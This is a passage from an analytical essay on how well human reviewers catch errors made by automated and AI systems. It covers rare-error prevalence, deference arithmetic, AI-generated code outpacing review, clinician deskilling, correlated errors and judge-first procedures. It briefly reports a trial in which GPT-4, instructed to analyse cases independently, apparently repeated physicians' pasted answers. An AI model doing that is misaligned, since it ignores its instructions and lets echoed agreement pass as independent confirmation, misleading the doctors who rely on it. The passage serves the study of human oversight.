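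The two settings differed in more than the number of cancers. In the laboratory, the radiologists knew they were in a study and that no patient depended on their answers. Evans and colleagues think this should, if anything, have made them less careful, but people may also try harder when they know they are being tested. The radiologists also raised more false alarms in the laboratory (27% compared with 20%), although this difference could be due to chance. That pattern would make sense if people who expect few cancers demand stronger evidence before they report one. Laboratory studies that changed only the frequency of targets also found that people missed more of them when they were rare. For example, *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* cites an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which misses rose from 7% to 30% as the share of images with a target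 fell from 50% to 1%.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and colleagues tried, including forcing people to respond more slowly and having two people search together. The only one that helped was interrupting the search with bursts of frequent targets and telling people how they had done, but it also increased false alarms. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention, based on an experiment in which 60 people searched for targets that appeared in 10% or 50% of trials. If they are right, slowing people down may just give their minds more time to wander.

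Breast screening finds three or four cancers in every 1,000 women, and a radiologist who checks the mammograms that software has cleared is looking for the even rarer cancers it missed. If the true number is four and the software flags 90% of them, the radiologist would encounter about one cancer in every 2,500 cleared mammograms. Experiments that plant errors, sometimes in a third or even half of the outputs, could therefore make reviewers look more watchful than they are in ordinary work.

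Evans and colleagues suggest that hospitals could routinely insert known cases to measure how many cancers their radiologists miss. Bainbridge had warned against the similar idea of artificially increasing the rate of computer failures to keep operators alert, because they would stop trusting the system. If a hospital inserted so few cases that its radiologists' trust in the software hardly changed, the cases probably wouldn't make them more alert either, so the hospital would learn how many errors they miss without reducing the number.

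### Why deferring becomes more reasonable

Rare errors are a problem even for a reviewer whose attention never lapses. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 1% are wrong. The reviewer catches 80% of the errors and wrongly rejects 5% of the correct outputs, which would be respectable in many jobs. The second column below shows the results if she performs equally well with a more accurate system.

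| For every 1,000 outputs | 1% wrong | 0.1% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 10 | 1 |
| Wrong outputs she rejects | 8 | 0.8 |
| Correct outputs she rejects | 49.5 | 50 |
| All rejections | about 58 | about 51 |
| Share of rejections that are right | 14% | 1.6% |

In general, if *e* is the system's error rate, *c* the share of errors she catches and *r* the share of correct outputs she rejects, then

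share of rejections that are right = *ec* / (*ec* + (1 − *e*)*r*)

When *e* is very small, nearly all of her rejections are of correct outputs (the second term in the denominator), because there are so many of them. For half of her rejections to be right, she could wrongly reject only about one in 124 correct outputs from the first system and one in 1,250 from the second.

When she disagrees with the first system, she is wrong about six times out of seven. If the only possible answers are yes and no, and her answer replaces the system's, her review raises the number of errors from 10 to about 52, because she misses two of the original errors and introduces about 50 new ones.

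She may still be right to reject an output, because some mistakes are worse than others. If missing an error is more than about six times as bad as a needless rejection, it makes sense to act on her doubts about the first system. With the better system, missing an error would have to be more than 60 times as bad. A missed cancer is arguably much worse than an unnecessary recall, so a radiologist can reasonably recall a woman who probably doesn't have cancer. Hospitals can also make a needless rejection less harmful, for instance by sending the case to a second radiologist instead of overruling the software.

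As the system improves, deferring to it becomes more reasonable in each case. Rooksby's air traffic controller, who accepted her system's report over what she saw herself, was reasoning this way. Feedback would also encourage deference. A reviewer who was told the truth about every output she rejected would keep learning that the system had been right, and would sensibly object less often. Eventually she might object to nothing, and every remaining error would get through.

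Fewer errors might still reach patients. The first system, with its careful reviewer, lets through two errors per 1,000 outputs, while the second, with no effective review, lets through one. So a hospital may be right to buy the better software even if its radiologists then stop catching mistakes. But it would be wrong to tell patients that a radiologist catches the remaining mistakes, especially if they are concentrated in one group, such as women with dense breasts.

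The example assumes that the reviewer performs equally well with both systems and that all her disagreements are equally well founded. Neither assumption is likely to hold exactly. The low-prevalence effect suggests that she would catch a smaller share of the rarer errors, though she might also reject fewer correct outputs. And if she rejects an output because the image belongs to a different patient, the system's excellent record is no reason to think she is mistaken. The arithmetic applies to a reviewer who has only a general impression that the output looks wrong.

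### Time and volume

Checks also take time. Reviewing 1,000 outputs takes a little over 8 hours at 30 seconds each, and about 167 hours, or roughly four weeks of full-time work, at 10 minutes each. If the reviewer in the example needed 10 minutes per output to perform as well as she does, she would spend about 21 hours for each error she caught in the first system and about 208 hours, more than five working weeks, in the second. A manager who saw these figures would be tempted to give her less time per output.

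A careful review can also use up the time the system was meant to save. Bainbridge cites a 1980 study by Ephrath in which computer assistance made overall performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions themselves and checking the computer added to their workload.

Software companies now face this problem on a large scale, because AI tools can write code faster than people can read it. Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, which a colleague reviews before someone merges it into the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studies a mid-sized company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests between January 2024 and April 2026. Among the 564 developers with at least three active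 months, the average number of pull requests per active developer per month more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. By then the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, but the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to review. The share that received any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. Automated review rose from about 19% to 84%. The typical reviewer still commented on about three pull requests a month, but approved roughly twice as many without comment as before.

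Two common measures of quality changed little. He and colleagues describe the merge rate as essentially flat, though it drifted down from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were *reverts*, which undo an earlier change, fell slightly. This is reasonable evidence against a sudden drop in quality, because developers would probably have had to undo more of the new code if it had often broken the product soon after release. They also looked for bug fixes by the same author in the weeks after an AI-authored change. Bug fixes were more common than after other changes, but new features were also more common by almost the same amount, which suggests that these developers were busier.

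The flat rates are much weaker evidence about whether reviewers were doing their job. A merge rate measures how much code gets through review, so it would stay high if reviewers approved everything unread. A revert happens only after somebody notices a fault and decides to undo the change, so the revert rate misses security holes that nobody has found and code that works today but will be difficult to modify next year. The rates could also have stayed flat because human review had never prevented many of the faults that lead to reverts, in which case the company lost little by having people review a smaller share of the changes.

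A review without comments isn't proof of carelessness either, since the reviewer may have read the change closely and found nothing to say. When He and colleagues compared pull requests by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size, the AI-authored ones received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to get from the first human review to a merge. So reviewers don't seem to have approved AI-written code more readily than other code. The company kept up partly by having people review more changes, but mostly by leaving a growing share to automated review. Among changes that got a human comment, the slowest tenth still took longer in 2026 than before the surge.

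This evidence comes from one company, which was unusually enthusiastic about AI tools and put no limit on its spending on them. Developers also chose when to start using the tools, so it is unclear how much of the extra output the tools caused. But reviewers had to deal with the extra pull requests whatever the cause.

### Loss of skill

Bainbridge also worried that people who stop doing a job lose the ability to do it. If so, a reviewer would gradually lose the ability that makes her judgement worth having. Sánchez searched the medical literature for direct evidence that AI has this effect on clinicians and found only one study, published by Budzyń and colleagues in 2025.

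Budzyń and colleagues looked back at colonoscopies, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Four Polish centres had introduced software that points out suspicious growths during the examination. The study compared colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors performed *without* the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The association between the software's introduction and lower detection remained after statistical adjustment.

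This is worrying, because a doctor who finds fewer adenomas unaided will probably also find fewer of those that the software misses. But the study compared two periods rather than randomly assigning doctors to use the software. Sánchez points out that the patients may have differed between the periods, or that detection may have varied with the season or already been falling. Even if the software was responsible, the doctors may not have lost skill. *Ethical and Legal Implications of Implementing AI in Gastrointestinal Endoscopy* says it remains uncertain whether their focus or the way they moved their eyes had changed. A doctor used to waiting for the software's prompt might recover quickly once she knows it is off.

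A later Norwegian trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), found no such loss. It followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without software, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which a doctor found at least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

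| Doctors | Before | With software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The inexperienced doctors found more polyps while they had the software. Pedersen and colleagues had expected this improvement to last, but after adjusting for which doctor performed each examination, they found that the group did about as well afterwards as it had at the start. Neither group did significantly worse after using the software than before.

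The Norwegian trial used a pre-planned comparison and followed the same doctors throughout, so it is stronger in some respects than the Polish study. But it isn't an exact replication. It counted only polyps of at least 5 millimetres, so it could have missed a decline in finding small adenomas. Three of the inexperienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase. Among the experienced doctors, who are the better comparison with the Polish group, the odds of finding a polyp afterwards were 0.93 times what they had been, but the confidence interval of 0.76 to 1.12 leaves room for a moderate loss. The software also hadn't helped these doctors while it was on, so they may never have come to depend on it.

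Neither study addresses the loss of skill that Bainbridge thought would come later. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of people who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation wouldn't have those skills. Even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had each performed at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began, so the results don't show how well doctors would check the software if they had trained with it from their first day.

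Bainbridge suggested letting operators run the plant by hand briefly in every shift, or giving them practice on a simulator. She recognised that nobody can simulate an unforeseen fault, so training would have to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. She also thought that the most successful systems might need the greatest spending on training, because their operators get the least practice on the job.

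A radiologist could similarly read some of each day's mammograms without software. If the software improves detection, though, the women whose mammograms she used for practice would get worse screening. Practising on old mammograms with known outcomes would avoid this and let her check whether she was right, which Bainbridge considered essential for lasting knowledge. But a practice set needs plenty of cancers to be useful, and Evans and colleagues' results suggest that a radiologist who finds cancers there may still miss them in ordinary work.

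## How much a second judgement adds when errors are shared

A skilled, alert and unhurried reviewer can still catch few of a system's mistakes if she tends to be wrong about the same cases. How much her judgement adds depends on how often she and the system are wrong together.

Suppose that a system is wrong on a share *p* of cases, and a person judging alone is wrong on a share *q*. Then

share on which both are wrong = *pq* + *r*√(*p*(1 − *p*)*q*(1 − *q*))

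where *r* is the correlation between their errors. It is 0 if the person is no more likely to be wrong when the system is wrong, and positive if their mistakes tend to fall on the same cases.

Suppose the system is wrong on 10% of cases and the person on 20%. If the correlation between their errors, *r*, is 0, both are wrong on 2% of cases, so out of 100 cases the person is right about eight of the system's ten mistakes. If *r* is 0.5, both are wrong on 8%, and the person is right about only two of the ten. The person is far less useful as a check when *r* is 0.5, even though their accuracy is 80% in both scenarios.

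On a yes-or-no question, two parties who are both wrong give the same answer, so their mistake looks like confirmation. Suppose a system is wrong in 10% of cases and the person checking it is wrong in 20%. If their errors are unrelated, they agree on 74 cases out of 100 and are wrong in two of those, or 2.7%. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, they agree on 86 and are wrong in eight, or 9.3%. That is almost the system's own error rate, so the person's agreement adds little assurance that the answer is right.

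The checker's disagreements are also less likely to be right when errors are shared. She disputes 26 outputs when the errors are unrelated and is right about eight of them. When the correlation between the errors is 0.5, she disputes 14 and is right about two.

*When Can Human-AI Teams Outperform Individuals* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) uses the example of two radiologists who are each right 75% of the time. If they trained at the same institution and rely on the same rules of thumb, their errors might have a correlation of 0.8. If they have complementary expertise, it might be 0.4. By the formula, both would be wrong on about 21% of cases at a correlation of 0.8 and 14% at 0.4, compared with 6% if their errors were unrelated. The correlations are illustrative rather than measured, but they show that a second reader from the same department may add little.

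### Adding deference

The formula describes two parties who judge separately. A reviewer who sees the output first may also accept some outputs without checking them, for any of the reasons behind automation bias. Suppose she does this on a share *d* of cases, misses an error with probability *q* when she does check, and never overturns a correct output. Then

final error rate = *p*(*d* + (1 − *d*)*q*)

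With the same system and reviewer, and *d* at 70%, the final error rate is 7.6%, compared with 2% if she had checked everything. The model overstates her accuracy because it assumes she never rejects a correct output, which real reviewers sometimes do.

It also assumes that she is no worse at judging the cases the system gets wrong than at judging the others. If the correlation between her errors and the system's is 0.5, she misses 80% of the system's errors even when she checks, and the final error rate is 9.4%, so her review removes about one error in 17.

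A hospital that looked only at the mistakes that got through might not know whether the radiologist had deferred to the software or made the same error on her own. Deference alone leaves 7.6% of cases wrong, and an error correlation of 0.5 leaves at least 8% wrong even without deference. Having the radiologist judge the mammogram before she sees the software's score could reduce deference, but it wouldn't help her see a tumour that both she and the software find hard to spot.

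### Hard cases

Errors can be correlated even if the two parties have never met and share no information. Software engineers worked out why in the 1980s while studying *N-version programming*. In this method, several teams separately write a program to the same specification, and the computer runs all the versions and uses the majority answer. Like a human check, it relies on the parties not making the same mistakes.

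Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, imagine the whole population of programmers who might have written such a program. For each input, some share of them would produce a program that fails on it. This share, written θ, measures how hard the input is. If an engineer picks two programs at random, both fail on that input with probability θ². Averaged over all inputs,

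share on which both fail = average of θ² = (average of θ)² + variance of θ

The first term on the right is the joint failure rate expected if the programs failed independently. The second is the variance in difficulty across inputs, and the actual joint failure rate exceeds the expected one by exactly that amount. The programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard, which Eckhardt and Lee thought unlikely in most applications.

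The same reasoning applies to people reading images. Suppose that nobody misreads the easy half of all mammograms, and that two readers each have a 20% chance of error on the hard half. Each reader is wrong on 10% of mammograms overall. Both are wrong on 4% of the hard half, which is 2% of the total and twice the 1% expected if their errors were independent. The correlation between their errors is only 0.11, so even a small correlation can double the share of mammograms that both readers get wrong. If only a fifth of the mammograms were hard, with a 50% chance of error on each, each reader would still be wrong on 10% overall, but both would be wrong on 5%.

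Adding more parties helps less when they tend to make the same errors. In one of Eckhardt and Lee's examples, the average program fails on 2 inputs in 10,000, and the engineers want a voting system that fails on fewer than one in a billion. Five programs would be enough if they failed independently, but it takes seventeen if some inputs are harder than others to a plausible degree. On an input that more than half of programmers get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. Similarly, adding radiologists to a vote would make the majority more likely to miss a cancer that most radiologists overlook.

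Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both programs came from the same population, so whatever was hard for one was hard for the other. But a person and a computer may find different cases hard. Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* shows that if designers deliberately make components different, joint failures can in theory be even rarer than if the components failed independently. Suppose half of all mammograms show dense breasts. The software is wrong on 20% of those and none of the others, and the radiologist is the reverse. Each is wrong on 10% of all mammograms, but they are never wrong on the same one.

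Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) applied this reasoning to the computer-aided reading of X-rays in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*. It suggests that a hospital choosing between two equally accurate programs should prefer the one whose mistakes its radiologists can spot more easily. It may be possible to find such programs, since the software and the radiologists seemed to miss different types of cancer in the German study that used software as a third reader.

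### Twenty-seven programs

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the independence assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program to the same specification. It had to read simulated radar data and decide whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. Knight and Leveson told the students not to discuss the project with one another, and answered their questions by email so that nobody would pick up stray hints. They accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a heavily tested "gold" program.

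Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results on 99% of the inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, this would have happened on about 127. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Programs written at universities on opposite sides of the country still failed on the same inputs. One Virginia program failed on 323 inputs, and one Irvine program failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected number of shared failures would have been less than one.

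Some of the students made the same subtle mistakes. Four programs compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in mathematics but goes wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one student, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, forgot that the angle could be 180 degrees as well as zero. Even the program by the most experienced real-time programmer shared several faults with others.

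Algirdas Avizienis, a leading advocate of N-version programming, and three of his former students objected to the experiment. They argued that its student programmers had worked casually on a small problem with too little testing, and that a rigorous process would have removed most of the faults. They also cited their own later experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, in which they found only one pair of identical faults among the 82 they removed before accepting the programs.

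In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed less often than those in any of the Los Angeles experiments that reported failure rates, though they conceded that one of those experiments may have used harder inputs. They added that counting identical faults was the wrong test, because many of the joint failures in their own experiment came from different faults, sometimes in unrelated parts of the programs, that happened to affect the same inputs. They also reported that a NASA experiment with 20 programs from four universities, in which one of their critics took part, had reached the same conclusion as theirs.

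The reply gives one side of a heated argument, but it is convincing on the main point, that the critics had not tested whether their own programs failed independently. The critics may still be right that better methods would produce fewer shared faults.

One of their objections matters more for human review than for the experiment. They complained that Knight and Leveson counted a joint failure even when the programs gave different wrong answers. Knight and Leveson replied that a system with no correct majority has failed, whether or not the wrong answers match. That is reasonable for a missile defence system, which has no time to ask anyone else. But if the software suggests one wrong diagnosis and the doctor another, their disagreement may prompt someone to look again.

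In Knight and Leveson's experiment, a single program failed on about 700 inputs in a million on average, while three programs voting together failed on about 40. If the programs had failed independently, the three together would have failed on about one. A second or third judgement can therefore be well worth having, even if it reduces errors far less than multiplying the error rates would suggest.

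### Other ways to share an error

Some cases are hard for everyone, but people and systems can also share errors because of how they learned. A radiologist and a program that learned from the same hospital's mammograms will both be unfamiliar with a tumour that is rare among that hospital's patients. Programmers may soon face a similar problem with N-version programming. *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun to experiment with it again because language models make extra versions cheap to produce. If one model writes all the versions, they will have even more in common than programs written by two students who never met.

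Correcting mistakes can increase the share of errors that two judgements have in common. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version of a program more reliable but may also make the versions less diverse. If a hospital retrained its software and its radiologists on the same past mistakes, both could make fewer errors, but a larger share of the remaining errors might be common to both.

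Errors from shared reference labels are harder to detect, because they affect the evaluation as well as the training. Knight and Leveson acknowledged that nobody would have noticed a fault shared by all 27 programs and the gold program. They thought this very unlikely, and it would only have strengthened their conclusion. Undetected shared errors are more likely in medicine, where developers often use doctors' judgements as the correct answers. If radiologists tend to overlook a certain kind of cancer, they label it as healthy and the software learns to clear it. A radiologist who checks the software then agrees, and an evaluation that uses the same labels counts both answers as correct. Biopsies only partly solve this problem, because doctors take them only when somebody already suspects disease.

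Finally, the reviewer may have learned the task from the system. A radiologist who trains with the software switched on learns from its marks what a suspicious spot looks like. If the software never marks a certain kind of faint distortion, she may never learn to look for it, and hiding the score from her later wouldn't make her errors independent of the software's.

The reviewer can also influence the system. In a commentary on using language models to extract data from published studies, Macnamara (2026) warns that repeatedly revising the prompts might reduce the independence of the coding. A researcher who rewords the prompts until the model's answers match her own cannot treat the match as confirmation.

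### Experiments on people working with AI

A person and a system often do worse together than the better of the two does alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of individual scores.

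Human-machine pairs did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than the better of the two working alone (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). The gain over people alone doesn't require any checking. If the system is wrong on 10% of cases and the person on 20%, she can halve her error rate by copying every output. The gain therefore doesn't show that human and machine complement each other, though it is sometimes taken as evidence that they do.

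The second result varied a great deal with who was better at the task. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both of them (*g* = 0.46). When the AI outperformed people, the pair did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same design for different tasks:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
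| Classifying images of birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. Whether or not they are right, the hotel figures show that shared errors can't fully explain such losses. If the errors had been unrelated, the person and the AI would both have been wrong on about 12% of reviews (45% of 27%), and choosing the correct answer whenever either had it would have left only those errors. Even if the errors had overlapped as much as these rates allow, perfect choices would have left no more than 27% wrong. The pairs were wrong on 31%, more than the AI alone, so people must have rejected many correct outputs.

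Results differed widely between experiments, and the average may depend on their date. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall effect in either direction among the studies from 2022 and 2023. Pairing people with AI reduced performance on decisions (*g* = −0.27), the type of task that most human checks involve. On tasks such as writing, the estimate was positive but not clearly different from zero. In more than 95% of the systems studied, the person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input, but the participants ranged from doctors to people doing small online jobs, so the average is a poor guide to any one hospital.

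Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, have since updated the analysis to cover only generative AI, with hardly any of the same studies. Across 420 papers, pairs again did better than people alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also included the AI alone, pairs again did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone (*g* = −0.35, interval −0.52 to −0.18). This suggests that more capable AI has not removed the losses, but it doesn't show that they have grown, because the intervals for the old and new estimates overlap. Pairs tended to do better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task, although the experiments also differed in other ways that might explain this.

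The update calls for some caution because AI agents did nearly all the work, from finding the papers to extracting the numbers. In the study that Macnamara discusses, eight language models did similar work, and their accuracy ranged from high to low depending on what they had to extract. Vaccaro and colleagues checked samples of 30 papers at each stage themselves and had a model from a different family check more. The two models agreed well, but Vaccaro and colleagues acknowledge that models from different families may make similar errors, so this agreement doesn't establish that the numbers are right.

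### Why average accuracy is the wrong measure

The table shows how three candidate reviewers would perform when checking software that is wrong on 10 of every 100 cases. The first two are the reviewers from the start of this section, one whose errors are unrelated to the software's and one whose errors have a correlation of 0.5 with them. The third is less accurate, so a hospital might reasonably prefer one of the first two, but it is rarely wrong where the software is wrong.

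| Reviewer | Her own errors per 100 cases | Software errors she catches | Correct outputs she disputes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrelated errors | 20 | 8 | 18 |
| Shared errors | 20 | 2 | 12 |
| Less accurate, different errors | 30 | 9 | 29 |

The first two checkers are equally accurate, but one catches four times as many errors as the other. The third is the least accurate but catches the most errors. She also disputes the most correct outputs, so whether she is the best choice depends on how serious missed errors and needless disputes are, and on how the hospital settles disagreements.

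The accuracy of the pair can mislead in the same way. If software is right on 90% of cases alone and 90% with a reviewer, the reviewer may have changed nothing, or she may have corrected five errors and introduced five new ones. The difference matters if the five she corrected were missed cancers and the five she introduced were unnecessary recalls. An average can also hide worse decisions by particular readers or on particular cases. Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, reanalysed a study in which 50 professionals read 180 mammograms, and warned that common methods of assessment may miss ways a computer aid makes decisions worse.

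A better measure compares the share of the system's errors that the reviewer catches with the share of its correct outputs that she changes to wrong ones. The catch rate is hard to estimate for a good system because it makes few errors. If the software is wrong on 1% of cases, 1,000 cases contain about ten errors. A reviewer who caught eight of ten might have a true catch rate from 44% to 97%.

Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must fail extremely rarely, no experiment can justify the assumption that separate versions fail independently. Screening errors are common enough to study, but a hospital would have to pool them over several years or many clinics. It would also need to identify them using evidence from outside the software and its reviewers, such as cancers that later appear in women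 whom both had cleared.

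## Judging the case before seeing the output

A hospital can keep software from influencing a radiologist's opinion of a mammogram by hiding the software's score until she has recorded that opinion. In this judge-first procedure, the reviewer examines the raw evidence and writes down a verdict, ideally noting how sure she is, before she sees the output. If the output agrees with her verdict, the verdict stands; otherwise, the case goes to a third judge, a step called arbitration. The hospital logs each verdict and any later change of mind.

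*Artificial Intelligence for Thyroid Nodule Diagnosis*, a review, recommends recording the clinician's first decision, the AI result and the final decision, and checking for changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right. Average accuracy can hide both kinds of change. In an experiment the review describes, 20 operators scanned the same five patients. Of their biopsy recommendations, 69.8% were correct before they saw the software's assessment and 69.2% were correct after. Only a log of individual decisions would show how many operators changed their minds, and in which direction.

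Many experiments use a weaker version of the procedure, with no third judge. The reviewer records an answer, sees the output, and may then revise her answer.

### A thousand cases

Suppose software and a reviewer each judge 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The software is wrong on 10% and the reviewer on 20%, and their errors are unrelated.

| | Reviewer right | Reviewer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Software right | 720 | 180 |
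| Software wrong | 80 | 20 |

The reviewer and the system disagree on 260 cases, which go to arbitration. On 20 cases both are wrong, so they agree and nobody looks at those cases again.

The procedure's benefit depends heavily on the arbiter. The software is right in 180 of the 260 disputes, or 69%. An arbiter who always sided with it would leave 100 errors in total, as many as the software makes alone. An arbiter who settled 80% of the disputes correctly would leave 72 errors, and one who settled 90% correctly would leave 46. Disputed cases are probably harder than average, so an arbiter with a good general record may do worse on them. Hiding which answer came from the software would also help, since an arbiter who knows can defer to it, as the reviewer might have done.

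If the reviewer's errors had a correlation of 0.5 with the software's, the joint-error formula gives only 140 disputes and 80 shared errors. The arbiter would then have to be right in more than 86% of disputes to improve on the software. A hospital could look for shared errors by asking someone to reread a random sample of the agreed cases. But in the original example only one in 37 of those is wrong, so rereading 74 would find about two errors.

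### Cognitive forcing

*Cognitive forcing* is psychologists' term for a design that makes people think about a case before they can accept an output. Doctors used it before AI, through checklists and "time-outs" before a diagnosis. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) applied it to AI advice in an experiment with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient to remove 75% of the time.

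Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately. In the cognitive forcing designs, participants had to choose first, wait 30 seconds, or click a button to see the suggestion. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its suggestion immediately picked the right ingredient to remove only 8% of the time, compared with 27% in the forcing designs. Without AI, people were right 49% of the time on the same questions, so forcing recovered less than half of the accuracy lost to the wrong suggestions.

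Across all questions, the forcing designs did no better than immediate suggestions (57% and 56%). Since they helped when the AI was wrong, they must have hurt a little when it was right, presumably because participants rejected some good suggestions. The three forcing designs didn't differ significantly from one another. The experiment is therefore evidence for making people stop and think, but not for judging first in particular.

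The benefit also varied with how much participants enjoyed mental effort, which Buçinca and colleagues measured. On questions the AI got wrong, forcing raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among those who enjoyed it more. Among the others, the share rose from 3% to 6%, which could be due to chance. A reviewer who dislikes checking may still avoid thinking about the case when the screen makes her wait.

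### Physicians and language models

*From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in which 70 American physicians diagnosed written cases with a version of GPT-4. The researchers had instructed the model to give its own analysis and then compare it with the physician's. One group saw the model's opinion before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary references, and could revise their answers after consulting the model.

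Physicians who saw the model's opinion first scored 85%, and those who answered before seeing it scored 82%, a difference that could be due to chance. The researchers designed the trial to detect a 10-point gap, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient, the group that saw the model's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16).

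This is some evidence that judging first doesn't give the best average result when the advice is good. The model alone scored about 90%, so physicians who moved closer to it would tend to improve. But the trial didn't include deliberately wrong advice, so it doesn't show which order is better for catching mistakes. A log of answers from before and after consulting the model can show where scores rose or fell. In the group that answered first, scores on diagnosis and next steps averaged 14.9 points higher after consulting the model, but they fell in 12 cases, or about 8%.

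In the trial, physicians who answered first pasted their answers into the model along with the case. The model was instructed to analyse the case independently before considering those answers, but it seems not to have done so. In a sample of cases, all three of the physician's diagnoses appeared in the model's own list 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the model wasn't given the physician's answers. A physician who found her diagnoses on the model's list could have taken this as confirmation when the model was partly repeating her answers. A hospital can prevent this by running the model on the case alone and hiding the result until the physician has answered.

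Some software gives users no chance to judge a case before seeing its output. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* (Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro, 2026) tested an assistant that listens to a consultation and displays possible diagnoses during it. Thirteen family doctors held 260 consultations with a simulated patient, with or without the display. When the assistant's leading suggestions were wrong, doctors who could see them submitted a diagnosis that matched one in 55.8% of cases, compared with 38.8% for doctors who couldn't see them. The difference was not statistically significant.

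The 38.8% matters for judge-first procedures because those doctors reached the same wrong diagnosis as the assistant without deferring to it. One likely reason is that the cases were difficult. Another is that the assistant's only input was the conversation, so if the doctor failed to ask about a symptom, both lacked that information. Hiding the display would have made the doctor's judgement independent, but the doctor and the assistant would still have had the same incomplete evidence.

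### An AI for heart sounds that gradually fails

The most direct test of whether judging first helps doctors catch a failing system had a discouraging result. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, asked 48 participants to classify recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. They describe the participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students. The rest were 19 junior doctors still working under supervision and 11 experienced doctors.

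Each participant judged 40 recordings in four blocks of ten, half of them abnormal. An AI system gave a recommendation for each. The researchers told participants that the system had been 96% accurate in validation, but had edited its recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first block, 60% in the second, 50% in the third and none in the fourth. In the fourth block, they also paired each sound with a visual display from a different recording, as an extra sign that something was wrong.

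Schlicker and colleagues showed half of their participants the recommendation before playing them the recording. The others listened first, gave an answer and their confidence in it, and then saw the recommendation and could revise. The researchers expected the group that listened first to be better at overriding bad recommendations.

Accuracy with the AI fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In that last block, the AI-first group got 65% right and the judge-first group got 52%, which is about what guessing would score on a yes-or-no question. But the answers the judge-first group gave before seeing the recommendations did not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks. They could still hear the difference between normal and abnormal hearts, but they gave up correct answers when the AI's recommendation was different.

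Only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the system had become less reliable, and 18 did when the researchers asked directly whether it had changed. Participants in the judge-first group became less confident in their first answers, although those answers were as good as before. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did, which suggests that some of them blamed themselves for the disagreements.

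Judging first gave the study's participants no detectable protection when they most needed it, but the study doesn't show that judging first makes doctors worse. The gap in the last block was 12.5 points, or one recording in eight, and scores varied widely within each group of 24. A simple 95% confidence interval for the gap, calculated from the published averages and standard deviations, runs from about −2 to 27 points. The groups' results changed differently across the blocks, and this difference was statistically significant, but neither group was better over all four blocks. A system that is wrong every time is unlike most real failures, and the mismatched displays make it hard to say what caused the result in the last block.

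### Why the experiments disagree

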